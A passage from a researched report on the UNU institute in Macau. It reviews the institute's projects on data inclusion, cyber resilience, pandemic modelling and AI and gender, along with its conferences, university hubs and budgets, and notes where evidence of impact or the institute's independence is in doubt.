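The Small Data Lab continued under a new name, Data and Sustainable Development. The computer scientist Mamello Thinyane and Debora Christine studied who gets left out of the statistics that governments use to measure progress on the SDGs. A country can have high average scores for education while some of its small communities do very badly.

They identified five ways in which people go missing:

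- Unknown voices belong to people whose existence the data collectors aren't aware of.
- Silent voices belong to people who, for personal reasons, can't speak up.
- Muted voices belong to people whose low social standing keeps them out.
- Unheard voices are those a survey fails to reach, perhaps because the people are offline or speak another language.
- Ignored voices are in the data, but the analysis leaves them out.

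The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. For example, a larger survey in more languages would help people who are unheard but not those who are ignored.

Mamello Thinyane's other project was on cyber resilience, the ability of people and organisations to keep functioning during a cyberattack, recover and adapt. He counted online bullying and surveillance as threats, along with technical ones such as ransomware. His team reviewed the cybersecurity strategies of about 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific to see how far governments were considering society as a whole. From the literature and their own research, they concluded that civil society organisations were more vulnerable than companies and governments. He argued that this vulnerability was a problem for everyone, because a society is only as resilient as its weakest parts.

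The team tried to apply this in Macau with Caritas Macau, a charity with about 40 service centres. They first helped the charity work out what risks it faced and what equipment and skills it had. They then ran workshops where managers learned to plan for attacks and technical staff practised making backups and encrypting data and messages. The researchers also built systems to improve the charity's data, especially on homelessness. Such training is probably more useful to a charity than another policy report, but Mamello Thinyane doesn't mention any test of whether Caritas coped better with attacks afterwards.

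According to Huang, he was also one of the main writers of the second edition of an international guide for governments on national cybersecurity strategies. The institute produced this edition in 2021 with the ITU, the World Bank, Interpol, Microsoft and others.

UN Women later paid for a similar project on women's organisations and human rights defenders in Southeast Asia. The researchers used a survey, interviews and an audit of each organisation's weak points, including staff habits and data protection rules. That work has continued, and the United Nations University budget for 2026–2027 includes $62,000 for research on women, peace and cybersecurity, with a paper on South Asia and a report on Timor-Leste due by June 2026.

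### Modelling the next pandemic

The strategic plan's two methods are clearest in a project on pandemics, which began in 2022 with money from the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative. Stinckwich, the head of research, thought Covid-19 had exposed a lack of trust between experts and the public. He wanted to find out how people with no medical training could help design health policy. He chose Brazil, Kenya and Vietnam because their problems were likely to differ.

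In each country, the researchers planned to build a participatory model with hospital staff, ministry officials and members of different communities. The groups would hold discussions with trained facilitators and play games that imitate how people affect one another in a pandemic. They would also see the results of a computer simulation, which they could correct. The project was meant to run in stages over five years, but in 2023 it was still a pilot and had no results to report.

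### The turn to AI

The institute already had a team on AI governance by the time of the Council's March 2021 report, but AI was still a small part of its work. Only two of the nine highlights in UNU Macau's year-end message for 2021 were about AI: an expert group looking for digital technologies, particularly AI, that would be ready to use in the next pandemic, and a panel discussion on ethics. The message was selective, but an institute that already saw itself as an AI centre would probably have included more AI work.

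The first two substantial AI studies came in 2022 and were about gender. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist, led a project for the ITU on AI policy in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. She distinguishes four risks to women. An AI system can discriminate by giving a wrong result because of someone's gender, spread stereotypes, exclude women from using or developing it, or make them less safe. Her team found that policymakers in the four countries were open to the idea of AI that is safe for women but needed clear guidelines. The team wrote a policy report and trained officials in the region.

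Arthit Suriyawongkul, who had come to Macau as a visiting fellow, worked on accountability. He was looking for ways to automate some of the work of auditing AI systems, because companies build them faster than auditors can check them. He gives the example of a court that uses AI to decide 10,000 cases a day, while human judges can hear only five appeals a day. The judges would keep up only if no more than one case in 2,000 went to appeal. This was his doctoral research at Trinity College Dublin, so it was only partly the institute's work.

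The institute took up synthetic data in 2024. These are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. A hospital, for example, could use them to help train an AI system without handing over its patients' files. But if the real records have too few people from some group, the artificial ones probably will too. Participants at the institute's AI conference that year developed policy guidelines on synthetic data, according to the Council's March 2025 report, published by the United Nations.

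### A closer look at AI and women's security

Fournier-Tombs also led a study for UN Women on how AI might help or hinder the Women, Peace and Security agenda in Southeast Asia. The agenda is a series of UN resolutions, the first from 2000, that call for women to take a full part in peace processes and security.

The team first sorted uses of AI into three categories. Peacebuilding uses included chatbots and tools to predict events or combat trafficking. Neutral uses were mainly social media. Conflict uses included disinformation and automated weapons. For each category, the researchers looked for examples in the region, risks to women, and technical or policy solutions. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 16 people with a stake in the subject and analysed social media. They planned an expert meeting to check the results once the final report was written.

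The findings the team described to Jesus in 2023 were mixed. People were very worried that social media could make women less safe, and Jaimee Stuart, a psychologist on the team, pointed to algorithms that show women more hate speech. But a Thai chatbot called SisBot helped women who had been sexually assaulted get immediate legal and psychological support. Min Yang, who did the social media analysis, found that civil society groups used the platforms to publicise women's needs and promote women as leaders. Groups based in one country often campaigned across the whole region, and some raised money this way.

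Sixteen interviews can show what people worry about, but not how common the harm is. The findings were also interim; United Nations University announced published research on AI, cybersecurity and the agenda in mid-2024. A bigger problem is that the study counts a women's group posting on a social network as using AI, which is true only in the sense that an algorithm helps decide who sees the post. A study of social media that never mentioned AI could have reported much the same findings.

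### Conferences, a network and hubs

Since 2024 the institute has put much of its effort into bringing people together. That year it held its first annual AI conference, on the theme "AI for All", and launched the UNU Global AI Network. According to UNU's *From Vision to Action*, the network began in April 2024 and had 124 members in 36 countries by the end of 2025, 72 per cent of them from the Global South. Members can propose blog posts, books and events, and carry out joint research. One joint project is on whether different countries' ethics, regulations and standards for AI safety can work together. The network also runs a youth competition, which drew 131 proposals from 47 countries in 2025.

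The conference has grown. In a statement relayed by Macau Post Daily (*UNU Macau AI Conference 2025 draws over 500 global participants*), the institute reported over 500 participants at the 2025 conference. It reported more than 800 people from over 30 countries for that October's full three-day programme, which also included the youth competition and a day on AI education. The institute scheduled the 2026 conference, on AI and education, for 25 and 26 November, with 12 workshops and training sessions on the second day.

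These figures measure activity, and it is much harder to tell whether a conference led anyone to change a policy. The funding also raises a question about the institute's independence. In its brochure for sponsors, UNU Macau (2026) offered packages starting at $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the two most expensive included speaking slots in the official sessions. Such packages are normal at a trade conference but awkward for an institute that presents itself as neutral and studies the risks of technology companies' products.

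The hubs may prove more important. A UNU hub is a partnership between a UNU institute and a university on a set theme. The university supplies expertise and resources and gains closer ties to the UN system. UNU launched the format in 2024 with four hubs in North America and Europe. The arrangement suits the Macau institute because it has few researchers of its own.

Pastorin (2026) reported in *UNU Macau launches 2 hubs in Chinese mainland* that the institute now has three hubs. The first, at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, dates from 2025 and covers humanitarian innovation and technology, a subject close to the old UNU-CS work on crises and displacement. The other two followed in April 2026, one at Tsinghua University in Beijing on ethical and responsible AI and one at East China Normal University in Shanghai on AI and finance. UNU has also raised the possibility of a double master's degree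 with Tsinghua on the global governance of AI, which would give the institute the joint degree that Huang wanted. In July 2026 the institute announced a further "RISE-hub" with China Agricultural University and the technology company Tencent, to spread AI skills in the Global South.

The institute now has competition within UNU. UNU (2026) confirmed that a new institute devoted to AI would open in Bologna that year. Italy pledged $40 million for its endowment and €2.5 million a year for its first ten years. Once the Bologna institute is running, work on AI governance will no longer do much to distinguish the Macau institute.

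### How much of the work was new

The institute's current focus areas are responsible AI, gender and technology, digital health and wellbeing, and participatory modelling. Only responsible AI and participatory modelling look like clear departures from UNU-CS's work. The projects divide in much the same way between new work and work continued from UNU-CS, although several have more than one origin.

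| Project | Main partners or funders | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant Tech and Apprise | Mekong Club, UN migration agency | UNU-CS |
| Digital gender gap | ITU, UN Women | UNU-CS |
| Data and Sustainable Development | Caritas Macau | UNU-CS |
| Cyber resilience | Caritas Macau, UN Women | UNU-CS staff and interests, on a newer subject |
| Pandemic modelling | International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative | The strategic plan |
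| Gender and AI policy | ITU | Demand for AI work, plus the older gender research |
| AI and Women, Peace and Security | UN Women | Demand for AI work, plus the older gender research |
| AI Econ Simulator | UN commission for Western Asia | Demand for AI work, plus the plan's interest in modelling |
| AI as a public good | Asian Development Bank | Demand for AI work |

The plan seems to have shaped the institute's research topics less than the work inherited from UNU-CS or the later demand for AI. Only the pandemic project seems to come from the plan alone. The plan had more influence on methods. The AI Econ Simulator, for example, applies systems thinking in a form that a funder will pay for in 2026. It combines language models with agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many individuals who make decisions and affect one another. Officials in Arab countries would use it to try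 out social policies before adopting them.

The 2026–2027 budget gives a rough idea of how the institute's work is divided. Its six programmes share $473,000 out of a total of about $5.8 million, and staff and running costs presumably take most of the rest. The two projects with AI in their titles, the simulator ($176,000) and the study of AI as a public good ($23,000), receive about 42 per cent of the programme money. Education and training, which includes AI courses for policymakers, receives $102,000. The programmes list 20 personnel, but the institute's research staff could be much smaller because one person may work on several programmes.

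Endowment income covers about three-quarters of the institute's budget, so it was under less pressure than most to follow the demand for AI, and it seems to have done so largely by choice. Its newest work has gone further into engineering. A July 2026 report listed by UNU Macau covers "agent harnesses", the software around an AI agent that controls what the agent can do and keeps it reliable. Bjørner's fellows worked on a similar problem when they spent years proving that train software was safe.

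The institute has set aside $80,000 as seed funding for staff with new ideas for research or training. One measure of the scheme's success is whether it supports systems thinking or the participatory approach, both pillars of the plan.
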